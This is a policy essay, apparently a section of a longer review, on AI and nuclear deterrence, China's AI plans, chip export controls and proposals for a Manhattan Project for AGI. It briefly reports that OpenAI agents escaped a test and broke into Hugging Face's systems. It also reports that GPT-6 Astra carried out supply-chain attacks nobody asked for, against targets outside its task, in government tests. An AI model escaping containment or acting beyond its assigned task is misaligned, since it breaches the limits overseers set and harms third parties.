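*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed case against Fearon's view. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, agrees that a disarming strike has been out of reach, but attributes this to cost. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of about ten by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford radar and laser satellites that look for submarines, underwater drones that follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. More accurate missiles would also allow smaller warheads, which he thinks could reduce the deaths from a first strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands and so lower the moral barrier to launching one.

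His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to counter each dollar the other side spends. He imagines that a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defense runs out of money first. If interceptors cost $100,000 and the enemy's missiles still cost $1 million, the defense can afford to keep up.

That is a hundredfold fall in the price of an interceptor, but Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall. In his example, a tenfold fall would make an interceptor cost the same as a missile. The attacker could then regain the advantage with decoys, which are much cheaper than either. So even if his forecast is right, the leading country may still lack a reliable missile defense.

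The tenfold forecast is also uncertain. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, which spend roughly half to two-thirds of their money on research and administration and most of the rest on making and launching rockets. If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require large savings on manufacturing and parts. Pimpale argues reasonably that this could happen, though the savings would have to reach every supplier. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

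Some of the physics favors Pimpale more than the critics suggest. He says lasers of certain frequencies can detect submarines down to about 200 meters in clear weather, which covers typical operating depths. However, his requirements for a successful strike don't include stopping weapons that arrive without a missile. Russia is already developing one, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, partly because it worries about American missile defenses. Fearon also relays a suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the nuclear powers could keep missile submarines in large inland lakes, such as Superior and Baikal, where foreign navies can't reach them.

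China and Russia would also see thousands of new satellites going up. This would give them years to respond, unless the leading country could build much faster than anyone has before.

### Hacking the command system

An attacker might not need to destroy the weapons if it could stop the order to fire them. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten a second strike, and hacking is also where AI has advanced most since the critics wrote. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found that models were improving at its hacking tasks faster than the earlier trend implied. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which is above High in its safety framework. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging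 Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR's August investigation.

These results make it hard to assume that AI will hack only about as well as people do. They are weaker evidence that AI could disable a nuclear command system. The Institute's tests use simulated networks, and Hugging Face is a company whose systems are connected to the internet. A nuclear command system is probably among the best-protected networks a government has, with parts that don't use modern computers.

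Weisiger says AGI would have no reliable way around an air gap, but air gaps sometimes fail. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges at a plant that wasn't connected to the internet, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive. Attackers can also use a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software or equipment before the victim installs it. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that a version of Astra without its usual cyber safeguards carried out such attacks in 29% of the Institute's simulated runs, compared with 6% for an earlier OpenAI model. So AI could make air gaps easier to cross. But nobody had asked Astra to carry out those attacks, and the targets were outside its task, so it would be reckless for a government to use such a system against an enemy's nuclear command.

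Hacking into a nuclear command system might not be enough to prevent retaliation either. The American system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and aircraft, and some countries have command bunkers 700 meters underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the captain to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes the Soviet Perimeter system. On most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no reply from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders, though experts disagree about whether it was ever fully deployed. Against such arrangements, a successful hack would mostly give the attacker time to complete the attack with bombs and missiles. The attacker also couldn't test its malware on the real network without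 risking discovery, which the target could see as the start of a war.

Early-warning systems are easier to undermine because the attacker only has to create doubt. Some countries plan to launch their missiles when sensors detect an attack, before anything lands. Pimpale doesn't expect AI to take over these sensors, but he thinks the skill Anthropic's Mythos has shown at finding software flaws could help an attacker confuse or delay them. Governments may add to the problem by using AI for early warning themselves. Horowitz points out that they would have to train it on simulated attacks, because there have been almost no real ones, and that an enemy might learn to fool it.

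A country that doubted a warning of attack might wait too long to launch the missiles in its silos, but its doubt wouldn't expose its submarines at sea. The easiest countries for AI to disarm are therefore those with few nuclear weapons and no good submarines, such as North Korea, which is Fearon's main example of a state that nuclear weapons protect.

### How much retaliation is enough to deter?

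Fearon's argument assumes that the threat to a few cities is enough to deter an attack. Caitlin Talmadge calls the theory behind this assumption the mainstream view and associates it with scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis (Talmadge, Narang and colleagues, *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11*). But the theory has serious critics, including Keir Lieber and Daryl Press in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* and Brendan Green in *The Revolution that Failed*, both of which Avey (2023) reviewed.

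Winter-Levy says American policy has long aimed at damage limitation, which means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible so that fewer land on American cities. Supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. If AI could reliably reduce a retaliation from 300 warheads to five, a president might take risks that would otherwise be unthinkable.

This is a stronger reply to Fearon than the unrealistic idea of a perfect strike, because it accepts his model of a crisis as an auction. A country that expects to lose two cities can bid higher than one that expects to lose twenty. It might win a crisis without firing anything, as long as both sides believed it had the advantage. Fearon agrees that AGI could make a first strike more likely to succeed in this way, but he expects the other side to respond by making its forces harder to destroy, as nuclear powers have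 usually done.

Adapting takes time, and how much time a country has depends on the speed of takeoff. Winter-Levy says the important comparison is between how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast the threatened country can adapt. Automated research might give the leader years of progress in a few months, and no navy could rebuild its submarines that quickly. But the leader would also need time to turn its new ideas into equipment and train people to use it. The most worrying case is a sudden improvement in analyzing data that the leader already collects, because it would require almost no construction and the other side might not know that it needed to start on defenses such as hanging nets over its roads.

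So a fast takeoff makes the third premise considerably more plausible. In a slow takeoff, Fearon's countermeasures should work, and a lead of a few months would matter little against a large nuclear power.

### Power without conquest

A country could gain a lot from AGI without trying to conquer or disarm anyone, possibly through political manipulation. Fearon, however, dismisses the idea that AGI could persuade huge majorities to believe whatever its owner wants. He expects it to increase distrust and division, which could hurt the leading country too. He worries more that AGI will help individuals and small groups make biological weapons, which a lead over China would do little to protect against.

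Economic coercion may not achieve much against a nuclear power. Winter-Levy says that sanctions, hacking and information campaigns have a very mixed record against nuclear-armed states on issues that are important to them. If a threat became serious enough, the target could always raise the risk of nuclear war. That option is probably enough to stop the leader in AGI from forcing China or Russia to give up territory or change its government.

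But most countries don't have nuclear weapons. Japan, Germany and Taiwan rely on the United States, which would have to risk its own cities to protect them. If China had a large lead in AI and stronger conventional forces, its neighbors might lose trust in American promises and accept China's terms. Nuclear weapons would still protect the United States from invasion, but they would do little to preserve its alliances.

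Wealth can also bring influence without threats. Other governments tend to accept the standards, currency and political preferences of a country they depend on for trade and technology. Fearon's example of North Korea, which is secure from invasion but poor and isolated, shows how little nuclear weapons do to counter this influence. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and had not been invaded when it broke apart in 1991, after falling far behind the United States economically.

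## Is China racing to AGI?

China's AI plans are mostly about using AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, and the latest five-year plan devotes half a sentence to it, but China specialists have found no state program to build it first. However, the fourth premise of the race argument is that China is racing or soon will be, so critics also have to show that Beijing is unlikely to start racing soon.

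### What the plans ask for

The main statement of Chinese AI policy is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), or AI Plus. The State Council, China's cabinet, wants to spread AI through six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. It wants AI agents and "smart terminal devices" to have a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Those devices include AI-equipped phones, computers and cars, so people replacing their phones could account for a good part of the rise. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the document. In a related manufacturing policy, translated by CSET, officials want industry to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models.

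The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature passed in March 2026, mentions AGI. A sentence encouraging work on several kinds of AI, including agents and robots, ends with an instruction to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, which translates the sentence, notes that the AGI clause is less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. The Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so the drafters may have meant something less dramatic than Americans mean by AGI. Still, according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), no consequential national policy document had mentioned AGI before.

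Readers of China's 15th Five-Year Plan disagree about its tone on AI. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing is playing it safe with AI* (2026) calls it "remarkably subdued". But in the Stanford DigiChina forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. He also notes military metaphors and references to "fierce international competition", and sees striking similarities to the Trump administration's plan. Both readings can be right, because the plan's enthusiasm is mostly for applications and for independence from American suppliers.

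Some of the work the plans support would also help an AGI project. In AI Plus, the State Council backs basic research on new model architectures and on very large computing clusters. An outsider would find it hard to tell this work from the early stages of an AGI program.

### Choice or constraint?

Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve many industries and are not aiming for AGI (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Company spending fits his account, since Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Transformer adds that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which a serious state AGI project would need.

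But low spending is weak evidence of what China wants, because Chinese companies have less capital and can't freely buy the best chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that for these reasons it wouldn't make sense for Chinese companies to bet everything on scale. If shortages explain their strategy, it could change when the shortages ease.

Beijing's response when Washington relaxed its limits is better evidence. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. Beijing made companies get its approval to buy them. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought it would be decisive, would have wanted as many as possible. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a 2026 paper for the Asia Society, Alvin Graylin says remarks by Howard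 Lutnick, the commerce secretary, suggest that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by that spring. Slow American licensing may be part of the reason. Even so, Beijing seems willing to give up some computing power now to help its own chipmakers, which makes more sense in a long competition than in a sprint.

The contrast between an American pursuit of AGI and a Chinese pursuit of applications is also less clear than it looks. Several prominent Chinese scientists think a system can't become generally intelligent without a body that acts in the physical world. They include Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner. If they are right, some of China's spending on robots is also spending on AGI, which Americans would miss if they looked only for giant language models.

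### Two powers on different paths

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), former Pentagon official Colin Kahl makes the best-known case that the United States and China are not in a single race. He divides the competition into four areas: the best models, computing power, influence over the technology and standards other countries use, and AI in physical systems such as factories and weapons. He argues that a lead in one doesn't bring a lead in the others. He expects an "asymmetric" bipolar world in which each country leads in some areas and neither wins outright.

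Kahl says American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10%. In a podcast two months earlier, Chivvis and Kahl's *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), he put the shares at about 75% and 15%. By these estimates, American companies have roughly five to seven times as much computing power as Chinese companies, a much larger lead than that of American models, which are only months ahead.

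Kahl's title overstates his argument. On the podcast, he listed a race to the frontier as one of five AI races and called the Chinese highly motivated "fast followers" who were "nipping at our heels". So he doesn't deny that China is competing at the frontier, though he thinks the frontier isn't the only contest.

Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, goes further and thinks Washington has mistaken competing companies for a state project. Zhipu (now Z.ai) gets over 60% of its revenue from installing models on business customers' own systems, and MiniMax gets about 70% from selling access to its models abroad. Alibaba published its models to attract cloud customers, and DeepSeek to attract researchers. In Graylin's account, China's dominance in open-weight models came from these separate business decisions, not from a government plan.

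This is good evidence against a centrally directed race, but weak evidence that the companies don't want AGI, since OpenAI sells subscriptions and also wants AGI.

Graylin also compares the competition to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. In his version, the United States chases the stag of superintelligence by itself and catches nothing, while China collects hares in the form of useful applications. The comparison holds only if one country can't build superintelligence alone, which is the point in dispute. It works better if the stag is *safe* superintelligence, because a country may be able to take its time over safety only if its rival holds back too.

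### The case that China is racing, or could start

The chief executives of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all said they want to build AGI. Their companies have far less money than their American competitors, but DeepSeek has shown that a Chinese lab can get close to the frontier with limited resources.

Beijing's goals matter less than the critics suggest. If AGI is near and a Chinese company builds it, the government could take control of the technology without having run its own AGI program. Graylin accepts that the state can direct these companies when it thinks vital national interests are at stake. Aschenbrenner's argument also does not depend on China already being committed to AGI, because he expected the Communist Party to recognize AGI's importance later.

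Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, has warned that China could make a covert commitment to AGI. Published plans can't rule this out, and neither can published models, since a lab may keep its best one private. Graylin says neither government knew much about what DeepSeek had invented before January 2025. He offers this as proof that Beijing wasn't directing the company, but it also shows that Washington can miss a Chinese advance.

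A very large program would be harder to hide. If five American companies divided Kahl's 70% evenly, each would have 14% of the world's AI computing power. A secret project that seized all the computing power Chinese companies control would still have less than any one of the five, and the Chinese companies would have to stop serving their customers. A smaller project looking for better algorithms could stay secret, but it would have to succeed with a fraction of a leading American lab's computing power.

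China's new five-year plan includes a national computing network that is supposed to pool resources and send work to underused data centers, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum. The plan also encourages organizations to move their computing to large public clouds. Schaefer puts China's cloud utilization rate at about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States, and says the gap exists because state-owned companies and government agencies have tended to run their own data centers. She sees both measures as ways to get more out of the chips China already has. Scattered data centers are a poor substitute for one large cluster when training a frontier model, but the network would probably give officials more say over how companies use their chips, which would help if Beijing later decided to concentrate them.

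The annual threat assessment that US intelligence agencies published in March calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model* quotes the agencies' judgment that China is "the most capable competitor" and reports that they think it aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. That is close to the goal Beijing announced in 2017, and China could reach it by having the most widely used AI. The defense publisher Janes reports that China's five-year plan also prioritizes "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and autonomous systems. These are good reasons to worry about Chinese military power, but they aren't evidence of a race to AGI.

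The evidence so far suggests that China's government is racing to use AI and to make its own chips, while some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI with much less computing power than their American competitors. That is enough reason for American officials to prepare for a Chinese AGI, but it doesn't show that Beijing is running a national AGI program that an American Manhattan Project would be racing against.

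### What the chip controls were for

If China is racing to AGI, the obvious way to slow it down is to limit its access to chips. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them to China, and it added more restrictions in 2023.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes export controls as half of a strategy. They limit China's computing power while industrial policy and foreign partnerships increase America's, and the growing gap is supposed to help the United States reach AGI first. The study estimates that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips and that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. A country that couldn't get them would fall further behind with each generation. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that officials at first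 worried about anyone misusing advanced AI, but that in 2021 and 2022 the worry narrowed to China and what it might do if it reached AGI first.

Programmable Mutter quotes Graham Webster's criticism in WIRED that this was a "high-stakes bet". The Biden administration accepted lost American exports and damage to relations with China, partly because, as former officials told Webster, it feared a Chinese AGI.

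Whether export controls help the United States depends on when AGI arrives, because the controls also give China a reason to replace American chips. Suppose the controls keep China two years behind until 2032, when Chinese chips become good enough to end the American advantage. The United States would still have its lead if AGI arrived in 2029, but by 2040 it would have lost that lead, and American companies would have permanently lost a large market.

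Farrell wrote in August 2025 that the bet seemed to be failing. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended looser controls partly by arguing that AI progress had plateaued. The benchmark gains of 2026 have undermined that claim. Brookings may still be right that the case for strict controls depends on how near superintelligence is, but by that reasoning the case looks stronger now than it did a year ago.

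Some reasons for export controls have nothing to do with AGI. Chan wants to keep American technology out of China's armed forces. Kahl worries that selling China better chips will help Chinese companies spread cheap AI around the world and build it into machines. For these reasons, even officials who thought AGI was decades away could support controls, though probably narrower ones.

### What the controls have done

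Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term by making large amounts of computing power hard to get. Chinese labs have stayed close to the frontier anyway, which he attributes to more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power in other countries and distillation. Many of their models save computation by running only part of the model for each piece of text, a design called mixture of experts, and by storing numbers less precisely, which also saves memory but can reduce quality. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that the grey market in chips is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it.

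The controls have also encouraged Chinese chipmakers. Chan reports that Chinese AI chips had nearly 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had at least 90% before 2023. The controls also cut Nvidia's sales, which could have raised the Chinese share that much even if Chinese companies sold no more chips than before. Their production plans are better evidence of growth. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips this year, and Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000 of its own.

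Quality is a bigger problem for China. Kahl said in November 2025 that the best Chinese-made chips were 60% to 70% as good as those Nvidia made in 2022. Chinese factories can't buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so they make several passes with older ones, which raises costs and ruins more chips. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

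Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if the labs had been able to buy all the chips they wanted, so the small gap between Chinese and American models doesn't prove that the controls failed, although critics often treat it as proof. Computing power may also matter more once AI does most AI research, so the controls may have had little effect on the race so far and still matter a lot at the stage Aschenbrenner worries about. But if that stage is far off, China will have had time to build its own chip supply.

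### Could race talk create the race?

If American leaders keep saying that AGI will decide who dominates the world, Chinese leaders may come to believe it. They might then start a crash program, which Americans would take as proof that they had been right.

Something similar has happened with chips. Chan describes China's effort to build its own semiconductor supply chain as "Manhattan Project-like" and says American restrictions greatly accelerated it. The first Trump administration stopped Huawei from having its chips made in Taiwan, and the Biden administration's controls then affected the whole industry. China already wanted to lead in semiconductors by 2030, so the restrictions sped up an existing effort. China was also responding to a loss of supplies, so this case is weaker evidence on whether speeches and strategy documents can have the same effect.

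The evidence on AGI itself is weaker. The five-year plan's half-sentence about it came after several years of American talk of a race, but Chinese officials could have picked up the idea from their own companies or from watching AI improve.

There is better evidence that race talk weakens the people in China who want caution. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its action plan, whose opening line describes a race for global dominance. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said the line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it is plausible, since American opponents of regulation also cite competition with China.

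In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that he also wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they would have room to slow down. China's Foreign Ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the global governance of AI. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS that Beijing sees calls to slow down as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. The same week, President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

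Beijing's refusal doesn't show that it is racing to AGI. Whatever it thinks of AGI, a country that is behind has little reason to slow down if the leader also promises to stay as far ahead as possible, so Amodei's proposal was a poor test of whether Beijing would accept restraint. The refusal also doesn't show that China's leaders are indifferent to the danger. In June President Xi Jinping had warned of a "loss of control" of AI, and a month later he said countries must work together to keep it under human control.

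## Is a Manhattan Project the right model for AGI?

Even if China started a national race to AGI, the United States could leave the work to private companies. The fifth premise of the race argument is that the state has to lead because companies lack the security, money or legitimacy to win. Supporters offer the Manhattan Project as the model, though they don't want to copy all of it. Aschenbrenner expects a joint venture with the AI labs, and Kuiken expects contracts with them. A fair test of the model is whether the features that made the wartime project work would also help with AGI.

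### The bomb and AGI compared

When President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, he said the United States had spent $2 billion on the Manhattan Project and employed 125,000 people at the peak of construction. The American economy produced a little over $200 billion a year at the time, so the project cost about 0.3% of output a year over three years. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, two former officials, Chessen and Martell (2025), put the cost at 0.4% a year, which they say would be $100 billion today.

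The wartime project had a clear goal. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in late 1938, and by 1942 they knew that a bomb needed enough uranium-235 or plutonium and a way to bring it together quickly. They weren't sure how best to make either material, so the army paid for several methods at once. In July 1945 they tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico, and the explosion clearly showed that it worked.

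AGI has no such test, and even GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 didn't settle whether it counts as AGI. A company can do without one because it can sell whatever it has built. But Kuiken's idea of a contract with industry to reach a fixed goal requires the government to know when the contractor has finished. Congress could choose a goal that is easier to check, such as AI that does research as well as a good team at a leading lab, but that would be different from what the Commission described.

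The history of the atomic bomb should also worry anyone who doubts that China is racing to build AGI. The United States began the Manhattan Project because it feared that Germany would get a bomb first. In late 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies learned that Germany was far from building one, but the project continued.

The Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviets details of the plutonium bomb, and they tested a close copy in 1949. Yet the project needed foreign scientists such as Enrico Fermi, who had left Italy, and Hans Bethe, who had left Germany and ran the theoretical division. An AGI project would have the same problem on a larger scale. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations says that the United States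 attracts the most talented AI researchers, but that China trains nearly half of the world's top tier. Excluding Chinese citizens would deprive an American project of some of its best people, but if it hired them, it would have to vet them better than Fuchs was vetted.

The biggest difference is who already has the expertise. No company was trying to build an atomic bomb in 1942, so the army could recruit physicists from universities and hire firms such as DuPont to build the factories. Today, Segal says, the ability to build frontier models and the knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses are mostly inside the labs. Most of the money is private too. The federal government put about $3.3 billion into nondefense AI research in fiscal 2025, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Companies were already investing about as much each year as a program on the scale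 of the Manhattan Project would cost. Unless a state project paid for things that companies neglect, much of its budget would fund work they would have done anyway.

The government was also the only customer for the bomb, and nuclear power stations came later, so the army gave up little by keeping its work secret. AGI would be useful to almost every business, and a government that kept it for the armed forces would lose most of the economic gain. If the government sold access instead, Chinese companies could try to distill its models, using their outputs to train models of their own.

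### The Commission's missing analysis

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan, raised several of these problems within days of the Commission's 2024 report. In Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, he mainly objected that the Commission had put an AGI project first among its recommendations and given almost no reasons for it. As far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in the report's nearly 800 pages, although it has a detailed section on competition with China in AI. He guessed that some of the report's authors had inserted the idea to see how people would react.

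The omission matters because the powers are so large. Ball notes that a DX rating wouldn't let the government seize private property. But by his reading, it would give the government priority access to every AI chip Nvidia sells, the chips already in American data centers, and the AI companies' own models. He thinks this comes close to command and control over anything officials consider necessary for AGI. The spending could reach hundreds of billions of dollars within a few years.

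Ball asked whether AGI is like a nuclear weapon or more like electricity, which every army needs but nobody would try to develop through a Manhattan Project. He also asked who would lead the program, whether the government would merge the top labs, and who would then choose between their technical approaches. At the time, the same government was trying to break up Google, which he called the world's largest owner of AI computing power.

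Kuiken answered that the Commission left the program's design to the executive branch. That is a reasonable response to a question such as who should be in charge, but it doesn't explain why the country needed the program.

Ball's technical doubts have held up less well. He expected the next generation of large models to disappoint, and he wondered whether anyone would need a $100 billion data center. Models have since improved enormously, partly because companies developed the reasoning methods that OpenAI had just introduced with o1, which Ball did mention. Companies have also spent huge sums on data centers. They did this without a government program, which makes it even harder to say what the government would have added.

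### Apollo instead?

Chessen and Martell want a large national program, but they would model it on Apollo. Matt Chessen was a career diplomat who led the State Department's AI strategy and served as deputy science and technology adviser to the secretary of state. He now works on the geopolitics of AGI at RAND. Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer and reported directly to the secretary of defense. Both have had to think about how a large department should use AI, which may explain why so much of their program is about adoption.

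They accept that leading in AGI is vital to American security and prosperity. But they reject the idea of a wonder weapon, a capability that brings a decisive advantage just by existing. They expect AGI to be useful in many fields, so they think the United States has to lead in applying it as well as inventing it. In their view, small targeted programs won't change a whole economy, and only the federal government can provide the coordination, basic funding and infrastructure. Their program would have seven parts:

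- wider adoption, through AI education and advice for small businesses, on the model of the agricultural extension offices that help farmers;
- civilian uses with measurable results, such as personalized teaching, health care and cyber defense;
- research on technical approaches that AI companies neglect, in case China finds a better route to AGI;
- research on safety and security, including the protection of models from theft;
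- a national data infrastructure, with data from robots and records of how experts solve hard problems;
- much more electricity, especially from nuclear power;
- diplomacy with China to prevent a dangerous escalation.

They object to the Manhattan model mainly because they think a secret military program would destroy public trust. They point out that nuclear power has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet Americans turned against it because they associated it with weapons and feared radiation. They also doubt that the United States would outbuild China in data centers and power plants. China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and is expanding its generating capacity five times as fast as the United States.

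The nuclear example is weak evidence about secrecy. The US government promoted civilian nuclear power quite openly from the 1950s, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl probably did more to turn people against it than anything the army hid during the war. The point about power plants is stronger, but it also applies to their own program, since they want to build so many plants.

Apollo is also an odd model for what they propose. It had a single goal, a deadline and a rival, and the last crew left the Moon in 1972, three years after the first landing. Helping small businesses use AI has no equivalent of a Moon landing. The agricultural extension service, which they mention only in passing, seems a better model.

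Their strongest argument for public money is that it could fund research on neglected approaches. Companies mostly pay for methods that already work, whereas the Manhattan Project paid for several ways to make bomb material because nobody knew which would succeed. This research would probably cost far less than $100 billion a year.

### The best case for a state project

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is the most detailed argument for a project. Jeremie and Edouard Harris work at Gladstone AI, a company that studies the national security risks of AI. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and data center builders.

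They start with the risk of theft. They believe China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, and that until the labs are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose". Beijing may know more about OpenAI's latest advances than Washington does, because American agencies can't lawfully spy on American companies and Chinese agencies face no such limit. They most fear that China will wait until an American lab is close to superintelligence, steal what it needs, quietly sabotage the lab and finish the work itself.

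The labs have weak reasons to prevent spying. A former OpenAI researcher's guess, shared with Harris and Harris, was that the company's leaders know about the spying but expect no serious punishment for bad security, and that better security would slow them down and let competitors pass them. Every lab might therefore prefer all labs to be secure, yet not improve its own security alone. This is a good reason for the government to step in, but a security rule that bound every lab would remove the disadvantage without a state project.

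Hardware is harder to secure through rules. American data centers use Chinese components that could hide tools for surveillance or sabotage, and most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan. Moving these supply chains to the United States would take years, so Harris and Harris want a new data center, using about a gigawatt of power, with security built in from the start. In April 2025, they thought construction might have to begin within months. A government could help by placing one very large order, arranging the electricity and using its priority powers to get the parts, a combination no single company could manage.

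Their last argument is about control. They want something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or small group could use superintelligence unchecked, and a way to pass its benefits to the public later. An elected government has a better claim to make these decisions than a company's chief executive does.

Much of their evidence is hard to check because the authors kept their key sources anonymous and blacked out part of the published text, including a description of the "denial" capabilities that the project would develop. They relay insiders' claims that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. If China had been doing that, its companies would have had less need for the distillation that Anthropic accuses them of, unless Chinese spies don't share what they steal with companies. It seems safer to conclude that the labs are easy to steal from than that China already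 has everything.

Harris and Harris also want the project to disrupt similar projects abroad, which could provoke the sabotage they are trying to prevent. They say the government can act on many of their recommendations right away, without a full national project. Their study is therefore a stronger case for securing the labs than for taking them over.

### Who could say no?

A drawback of public control is that a single program would put more power in fewer hands. While several labs compete, a company can refuse a government request, and a researcher who objects to a project can leave for a competitor. Segal describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while the American military was using its Claude model in operations in Iran. If Anthropic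 had been part of a national project, it could not have objected as an independent company.

Private control isn't safe either. Segal thinks labs with superintelligence could use it to launch cyberattacks or even seize power. Harris and Harris are right that existing checks and balances weren't designed for superintelligence, whether a company or a government agency controls it. A government project could be safer than a private lab if Congress, the courts and outside experts could inspect it and stop it. But the secrecy of a Manhattan Project, which is meant to keep China out, would make this oversight much harder.

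### What Washington has built instead

In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy. The order described an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes an initiative to build the world's most powerful scientific platform. Officials hope to double the productivity of American research by giving scientists better AI, data and supercomputers. Banyan Hill's *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*, an investment newsletter that quoted the order's comparison, instead presented the mission as a race to superintelligence.

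The Genesis Mission works through grants and partnerships. According to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026), teams from national laboratories, universities and companies compete to work on a list of challenges, which had grown to 33 by July 2026 and included designing weapons components faster. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year.

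The Genesis Mission's budget is tiny by wartime standards. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Even if all of that were for a single year, it would be less than a tenth of Chessen and Martell's $100 billion. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft in November 2026 offered at most about $468 million for Genesis work, and temporary funding was due to run out on December 11. In April, the department's chief of staff had said the department needed "a lot more" funding but struggled to say how much, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs 'a lot more' funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*.

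*Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that the White House has meanwhile asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion. That one-year cut would be almost as large as the total all the agencies have promised to Genesis.

Genesis is a program for using AI in science, though it has the Manhattan Project's name and some of its laboratories. It is closer to the research and data parts of Chessen and Martell's plan than to anything the Commission proposed.

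Two later efforts have misleading names because they include "Super Intelligence," a phrase that now also covers ordinary AI in official documents. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that on September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows.

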